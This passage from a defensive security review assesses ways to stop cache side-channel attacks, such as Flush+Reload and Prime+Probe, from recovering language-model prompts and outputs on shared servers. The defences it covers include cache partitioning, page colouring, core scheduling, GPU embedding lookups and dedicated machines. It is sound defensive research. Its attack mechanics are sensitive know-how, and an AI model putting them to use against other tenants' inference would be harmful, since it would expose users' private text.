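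OTRO therefore adds dummy lookups at the end of each prompt until the total reaches a multiple of 1,600. This brings the average back to about 46 candidates, so an attacker learns almost nothing from the count beyond the length. The padding takes up to 91.5 milliseconds, but most of that time overlaps with the GPU's work.

The prompt's length remains visible, and it reveals more about long prompts. For prompts above 500 bytes, it narrowed the 20,000 candidates to about two. An observer could therefore use the length to recognise a known document, such as a contract that a company suspects an employee of having uploaded, but could not reconstruct an unknown prompt from it. A server could prevent this recognition by padding prompts to a few standard lengths, which would create extra work for the GPU.

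An observer can also still see when requests arrive and how long the server works on them. OTRO's security proof covers an observer who sees every cache line the program touches, but not one who measures how long instructions take or sees which way branches go. The code that compares keys still contains a branch that depends on the text. The researchers write that replacing it with a conditional move, an instruction that selects a value without branching, would solve this problem.

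The part of the tokenizer that joins characters into tokens is not fully oblivious either. It processes one word at a time in a small buffer, and its memory accesses can reveal the word's length and how many tokens it contains. Lee and colleagues consider this harmless because an observer already knows the length of the input, but that total does not reveal the length of each word, and a long series of word lengths could narrow down the text considerably. Weiss and colleagues cite an attack on network traffic that inferred replies from the lengths of encrypted tokens. A fixed-size buffer that the program always updates in full would prevent this leak, but Lee and colleagues leave it for future work.

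Both research groups also protect only part of a token's path. OTRO covers the tokenizer and detokenizer and assumes that the embedding table is in a GPU's protected memory. Umar and colleagues protect the embedding table and assume that a trusted device tokenizes the text before sending it. A server that does all these steps on its CPU would have to combine the two approaches.

The server would also have to hide how it chooses the next token from the model's probabilities. Umar and colleagues do this by scanning all the probabilities for the highest one without branching, which took less than 0.4% of the generation time. They tested only this rule, which is the simplest. Many services instead choose at random among several likely tokens, and the code for that would need its own protection.

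Servers that skip part of the model also need to protect their weights. *SparSEEty* suggests storing the neurons' weights in a random order in an encrypted model file. It warns that an attacker who can send prompts could still learn the order, because it stays the same between requests, and names ORAM as a more principled solution with more overhead.

ORAM would probably defeat the purpose of skipping weights. In a layer with 16,384 neurons, a tree-based ORAM with four places per bucket would read about 60 neurons' weights to fetch one neuron's. If 8% of the neurons were active, the server would read almost five times as much data as one that skips nothing.

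## Partitioning caches, separating cores and moving the lookup to the GPU

Oblivious lookups require new serving software. An operator who can't change the software can instead give the model server and untrusted programs separate parts of the cache, separate cores or separate machines. Another option is to do the embedding lookup on a GPU, where programs on the CPU cannot observe it. Both 2025 papers on shared embedding tables recommend dividing the cache with Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT), but CAT alone does not stop the attack they describe.

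### How Cache Allocation Technology divides a cache

Each set in a 20-way cache has 20 slots, called ways. CAT uses a mask to control which ways a program may fill with new lines. The mask is a string of bits that each stand for an equal share of the cache, so each bit of a 20-bit mask stands for 5%.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *User Interface for Resource Control feature (resctrl)* (2016), an administrator assigns masks through a special directory:

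1. At first, every program belongs to a default group whose mask has all bits set to 1, so it can fill the whole cache.
2. The administrator removes some bits from the default group's mask. Without this step, other programs could still fill the ways meant for the model server.
3. The administrator creates a subdirectory, which creates a new group, and gives it the bits that are now free.
4. The administrator adds the server's processes to the new group.

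Suppose a processor has a 30 MB last-level cache with 20 ways, so that each way holds 1.5 MB. The administrator could divide it like this:

| Group | Mask | Ways | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | 1111 1111 0000 0000 0000 | 8 | 12 MB |
| All other programs | 0000 0000 1111 1111 1111 | 12 | 18 MB |

Some Intel processors accept only masks whose 1s are all next to each other, as they are here. It is best to divide the cache before the server and the tenants' programs start, because a new mask doesn't evict lines that a program has already loaded into its old ways.

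This division defeats ordinary Prime+Probe on the last-level cache. An attacker can fill only 12 of the 20 slots in a set. When the model server reads new data, the cache line goes into one of the other eight slots and evicts none of the attacker's lines, so the attacker's second reading is fast whatever the server does. *A Novel Scheduling Framework Leveraging Hardware Cache Partitioning* (2017), which proposes such partitions for containers, reaches the same conclusion about Prime+Probe from other cores.

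### Why CAT leaves shared pages exposed

Gao and colleagues write that CAT can eliminate attacks on the last-level cache, including Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe. Adiletta and Sunar expect that giving each process its own cache ways would keep the attacker's timings from revealing anything meaningful. Neither group tested its claim. A table in *Volcano* (2021), a paper on a different side channel, also lists CAT as a defence against Flush+Reload.

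The claim about Flush+Reload is wrong. CAT restricts where a program may put new lines, but not which lines it may read. In the example above, an attacker who shares the embedding table's pages could still do the following:

1. The attacker evicts a line of the table. The flush instruction works on a line in any way.
2. The server looks up the token, and the line enters one of the server's eight ways.
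3. The attacker reads the same address. The processor finds the line in the server's ways and delivers it quickly, which tells the attacker that the server used it.

The Linux kernel documentation, whose copyright Intel holds, explains that under Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT), a program can still read cached data outside its own area, and flush instructions can still evict that data. *CATalyst* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2016), which had two co-authors who worked at Intel, states that CAT restricts only the ways that a miss can fill. *DAWG* (Kiriansky, Lebedev and colleagues, 2018) adds that, according to Intel's own manual, an access hits whenever the line is in any of the cache's ways, and concludes that Flush+Reload still works.

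The mistake may come from CATalyst, a system that builds on CAT and does stop Flush+Reload, but does so because its hypervisor never lets two virtual machines share a protected page. *Timing Cache Accesses to Eliminate Side Channels in Shared Software* (2020) similarly points out that CATalyst and Apparition, another system that uses CAT, either forbid shared software or leave it unprotected.

Even completely separate caches would not be enough, because the processor keeps copies of a shared line consistent across the whole machine. Gao and colleagues mention attacks on shared memory that work between programs on two different processor chips. An operator therefore has to stop sharing the model's pages first. CAT is then useful against an attacker who falls back on Prime+Probe.

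### How many tenants CAT can separate, and how much it slows them

The first server processors with CAT supported only four groups, and *Volcano* gives the limit as 4 or 16, depending on the processor. Those first processors also required at least two ways per group, so a 20-way cache could have at most ten separate parts. Liu and colleagues estimated that a cloud server might run up to 16 small virtual machines per core, far too many for each to have its own part. A host that runs one model server needs only two groups, as in the example, because only the server needs protection from everyone else. The limit matters more if every tenant runs a private model.

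CATalyst avoids the limit by using CAT to lock individual pages into the cache. It reserves two ways, loads protected pages into them and then prevents any program from filling those ways. The pages stay in the last-level cache, so an attacker can't evict them and watch for their return. Liu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 0.7% on one set of standard test programs and 0.5% on another.

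The two reserved ways hold 64 pages per processor core, or 1,024 pages (4 MB) on a 16-core processor. Llama 3's detokenizer table takes up about 1,002 pages at 32 bytes per entry, so it would just fit if one server received all the space. The embedding table takes up more than 250,000 pages, too many for any cache of this kind. Locking pages would also not stop an attacker who runs on the server's own core and watches the L1 cache.

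CAT leaves a smaller leak even between programs that share no pages. Each cache set keeps a record of recently used lines, which the cache uses to choose what to evict, and CAT does not divide this record. Kiriansky and colleagues show how one program's reads in its own ways can change which line the cache evicts from another program's ways. Nobody appears to have used this to recover a language model's text.

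Kiriansky and colleagues designed DAWG, a modified cache, to close these gaps. It serves a program only from the program's own ways, gives each group a separate record of recent use and limits the flush instruction to the program's own lines. If two tenants read the same page, the cache holds a copy for each, so they can share pages safely. But DAWG requires new hardware, and its designers tested it only in simulation and on an ordinary processor that imitated some of its effects.

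The simulations also indicate how much a smaller share of the cache slows programs down, since CAT and DAWG perform almost identically when programs share no data. With half of the last-level cache, the six general programs reported lost at most 2% of their speed, and programs that analyse large networks lost up to 15%. The loss is greatest when a program's data fits in the whole cache but not in its share. In the worst such case, losing one of the cache's 16 ways slowed a program by 30%.

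A language model running on the CPU should lose little speed from cache partitioning, because its weights are hundreds of times larger than the cache. The server in the example has to fetch nearly all of its 8.5 GB of weights from main memory for every token, whether it can use 12 MB of cache or 30 MB. Limiting the server to a small share of the cache might speed up other programs sharing the cache, since the weights could no longer push out their data. No published test has measured this for a language-model server.

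### Page colouring

Page colouring divides the cache by sets instead of ways and needs no special hardware. A page's physical address determines which sets of the last-level cache its lines can use. The operating system groups pages into colours, so that pages of different colours never use the same sets, and allocates pages so that no two tenants share a colour.

On the Intel processors that Liu and colleagues describe, each core's portion of the last-level cache has 2,048 sets and a page covers 64 of them, so there are 2,048 ÷ 64 = 32 colours. Tenants with no colours in common can't share a physical page either, because each page has only one colour. Strict page colouring therefore stops both Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload between tenants on the last-level cache, but tenants lose the memory savings of page sharing.

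Page colouring cannot protect the L1 cache on these processors, because the cache has 64 sets and every page covers all of them. Weiss and colleagues list page colouring among the measures that could weaken their attack on the detokenizer. Without shared pages, their attacker would lose the signal from the library code, but the detokenizer's lookups would still leave the same traces in the L1 cache.

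The main drawback of page colouring is that a tenant's share of the cache must equal its share of the memory (Saileshwar, Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021, *Bespoke Cache Enclaves*). On a machine with 64 GB and 32 colours, each colour contains 2 GB. A tenant with an 8.5 GB model and 2 GB of working memory needs six colours, and so gets 19% of the cache even though the model hardly benefits from it. A program that needs a lot of cache and little memory would leave memory unused.

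Page colouring also rules out the 2 MB pages that servers use to speed up address translation, because a page that large covers every colour. Kiriansky and colleagues consider these pages critical to the performance of public clouds.

*A Software Approach to Defeating Side Channels in Last-Level Caches* (Zhou, Reiter and Zhang, 2016) describes a more flexible software defence built into the operating system. It monitors the pages that tenants share and stops the tenants from sharing cache lines. It also controls which pages the processor may cache, to prevent Prime+Probe.

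### Randomised cache indexing

A randomised cache scrambles addresses with a secret key before it chooses a set, so an attacker can't calculate which addresses conflict with the victim's. The cache changes the key regularly, in case the attacker finds such addresses by trial and error.

The CEASER design shows how hard it is to choose the right interval. Moinuddin Qureshi presented it in 2018, reporting a slowdown of about 1% and calculating that it would withstand many years of attack. A year later, Qureshi published faster ways of finding conflicting addresses. CEASER could resist them only by changing its arrangement so often that the overhead would be prohibitive, so Qureshi proposed a revised design.

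Randomisation also leaves the cache shared. An attacker's data can still evict the victim's, and vice versa, as *Analysis of Root Causes and Defense Strategies for Attacks on Microarchitectural Optimizations* (2022) notes. An attacker can therefore measure how much of the cache the victim occupies without knowing which sets it uses. Kelemework (2023), in *INTERFACE*, lists these occupancy attacks alongside Prime+Probe as severe risks, and *MI6* (2018), which presents a secure processor, rejects randomised caches because of them.

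Cache occupancy is probably too coarse to reveal individual tokens. One detokenizer lookup loads a line or two into a cache that holds hundreds of thousands of lines, while the model's weights stream through at the same time. An attacker would more likely learn when the model is running and for how long. But Flush+Reload still works on a shared page in a randomised cache, because the cache puts the line in the same place for everyone who reads it.

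### What current server processors offer

Only some of these cache defences exist in products:

| Defence | Flush+Reload on shared pages | Prime+Probe on the last-level cache | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT and similar features | Still works | Mostly stopped | Intel and AMD servers, some Arm servers |
| DAWG | Stopped | Stopped | Research design |
| Page colouring | Stopped if tenants have separate colours | Stopped | A few specialised systems |
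| Randomised indexing | Still works | Harder | Research designs |

AMD calls its version Platform Quality of Service, and Linux controls it through the same directory as CAT. AMD's EPYC server processors also have several last-level caches, each serving its own group of cores, so an operator can block Prime+Probe on the model server's last-level cache by giving the server a whole group, without setting any masks.

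Arm's equivalent is Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM). It is an optional part of the architecture, so an operator has to check whether both the processor and the kernel support it. Consumer processors usually lack CAT for the last-level cache, according to Gao and colleagues, even though most people who run models locally use such processors.

Intel's processors spread addresses over the last-level cache with an unpublished formula. Unlike randomised indexing, the formula is fixed, and Liu and colleagues cite researchers who worked it out.

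Programs with separate cache partitions can still share the connections between the cores and the cache. *Volcano* and *Lord of the Ring(s)* (2021) describe attacks that measure the delays caused when two programs send data over the same stretch of these connections at once. Neither paper describes an attack on a language model, and a model that constantly fetches weights would create a lot of traffic unrelated to any particular token.

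### Keeping other programs off the server's core

Disabling simultaneous multithreading blocks the L1 cache attack on the detokenizer, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker and the server can no longer run on the same core at the same time. It does not stop Flush+Reload or Prime+Probe on the last-level cache, since both work from other cores.

Weiss and colleagues put the performance loss at 25% to 35% and call the measure unattractive for people who run models locally. The figure comes from a test by the technology site TechSpot (2019), which ran desktop software on two Intel desktop processors:

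| Program | Loss on six cores | Loss on four cores |
|---|---|---|
| Cinebench (rendering) | 24% | 26% |
| Blender (rendering) | 25% | 29% |
| Corona (rendering) | 31% | 33% |
| WinRAR (file compression) | 36% | 39% |

These programs keep every core busy, so they benefit more than most from a second thread per core. Several games lost almost no performance on the six-core processor. TechSpot did not test servers or language models.

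A model that runs on the CPU would probably lose much less than 25% while generating a reply, because it spends most of that time waiting for weights from main memory, and a second thread on the core doesn't make the memory faster. Other programs on the machine could lose the full amount, and a provider that sells each hardware thread as a virtual processor would have half as many to sell. Still, *Lord of the Ring(s)* reports that cloud providers and users increasingly disable multithreading. Many Arm server processors, including Amazon's Graviton, run only one thread per core.

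Core scheduling, which Linux has supported since version 5.14, gives up less performance than disabling multithreading. The administrator tags the processes that trust one another, and the kernel lets two threads share a core only if they have the same tag. If the model server has two threads ready to run, they can share the core with no loss of performance. If it has only one, the other half of the core stays idle, much as it would with multithreading disabled. The loss depends on how often two threads with the same tag are ready to run at once.

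Both measures still let programs take turns on the same core, so an attacker who runs right after the server can examine what the server left in the L1 cache. The attacker learns much less this way than by running at the same time as the server, because a turn often lasts long enough for many other memory accesses to obscure the traces of one lookup. *Lord of the Ring(s)* mentions proposals to clear the caches whenever the core switches programs. An operator can also reserve a few cores for the server, so that other programs cannot use them either at the same time or in turn.

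Owners of Intel's hybrid consumer processors may have an option with even less overhead. The slower cores lack multithreading, so confining the token-conversion process to those cores should block the attack while leaving multithreading on for everything else. The conversion takes so little work that using a slower core should hardly affect performance, but nobody has published a test of this.

### Moving the embedding table to the GPU

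Unlike CAT, looking up embeddings on the GPU stops Flush+Reload on the embedding table even if the attacker can map the model file. This is why Gao and colleagues' attack failed on Hugging Face's Transformers.

A 1.05 GB embedding table takes up roughly 9% of the memory on a 12 GB graphics card, enough to matter to someone trying to fit a large model onto it, but only 1.3% on an 80 GB data-centre card. Some models, such as Google's Gemma, also use this table to calculate the probabilities of the next token, so a GPU that does this calculation already has a copy.

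Moving the lookup to the GPU doesn't have to slow the model down. The slowdown that llama.cpp's developers reversed came from copying the whole table to the GPU, which is unnecessary if the table stays there.

The tokenizer and detokenizer still run on the CPU, so Weiss and colleagues' attack works even when the entire model is on the GPU. An operator who moves the embedding table there should also keep untrusted programs off the CPU cores that handle text.

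Moving the lookup to the GPU also exposes it to other programs on the same GPU, which has its own caches. Gao and colleagues suggest that Invalidate+Compare, an existing attack on GPU caches, might be able to observe the embedding table, but they did not test it. Like Prime+Probe, the attack depends on conflicts within cache sets and would leave many candidate tokens, though it also shows how heavily the victim uses each set.

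The best evidence that GPU caches can leak a language model's text is Ding and colleagues' attack on mixture-of-experts models, which required the attacker to share the model's GPU memory. No published attack appears to have recovered text from a dense model's embedding lookup on a GPU.

These attacks require the attacker to run code on the same GPU. A server operator can reserve the GPU for the model and deny tenants access to it. That is harder on a personal computer, where ordinary programs can normally use the GPU.

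### Dividing one GPU between tenants

Providers that want to share a card can use Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides some data-centre GPUs into as many as seven instances. Each instance has its own processing units, memory and section of the second-level cache. This separates tenants more strongly than CAT does, because a tenant in one instance can't read the memory or cached data of another.

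However, this separation is incomplete. Researchers found in 2023 that MIG did not divide the last level of the address-translation cache on Nvidia's Ampere GPUs, and they used that shared level to pass data secretly between instances. The programs in both instances cooperated in that experiment. Spying on a program that doesn't cooperate is harder, and nobody appears to have recovered a language model's text across MIG instances.

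Fixed instance sizes can waste a lot of memory. An 80 GB H100 can provide seven 10 GB instances. A tenant with an 8.5 GB model and 2 GB of working memory needs 10.5 GB, slightly more than a 10 GB instance holds. The next size is 20 GB, so the card could serve at most four such tenants, each with its own copy of the weights and almost half of its memory unused.

### One customer per machine

Giving each customer a whole machine ends the sharing of caches, cores, connections and GPUs. This stops all attacks that other customers could make from inside the machine, including any that researchers haven't discovered yet.

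The drawback of giving each customer a separate machine is idle hardware. If ten customers each keep a model busy for a tenth of the time, the provider needs ten machines, each idle 90% of the time. A single shared machine could do the same work if the requests never coincided. Real requests do coincide, so the provider might need two or three, still far fewer than ten.

This separation reduces efficiency more for language models than for most programs, because a server can process several conversations in one pass through the weights. If a pass takes a CPU 85 milliseconds, a single conversation gets at most about 12 tokens per second. Ten conversations sharing each pass could approach 120 tokens per second in total, if the machine's cores can keep up with the arithmetic. Giving ten customers separate machines would take ten times the hardware to produce the same output, even with every machine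 busy.

A provider can avoid most of this waste by dedicating the machine to the model instead of to a customer. Customers send their prompts over the network and run no code of their own on the machine, so they cannot probe its caches. The server can still process their conversations together.

Customers can still measure how long a dedicated server takes to answer. Kiriansky and colleagues warn that even a remote service can leak information this way if one request changes the contents of its cache and so makes a later request faster or slower. Reusing work on earlier prompts creates this kind of leak, so the server still has to keep different accounts' results apart.

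Renting a whole machine also doesn't protect customers from software that they install themselves. A personal computer isn't shared with other customers, but Gao and colleagues' attack works there because the attacker is an application that the owner chose to run. A machine is safe from cache attacks only if every program on it is trustworthy.

None of these measures helps against the machine's operator, who sets the cache masks, decides which programs share a core and controls the hypervisor. DAWG deliberately gives trusted system software access to every tenant's part of the cache. If the model runs in a confidential virtual machine, having no other tenants probably makes the operator's attack easier, since there is less unrelated activity to filter out.
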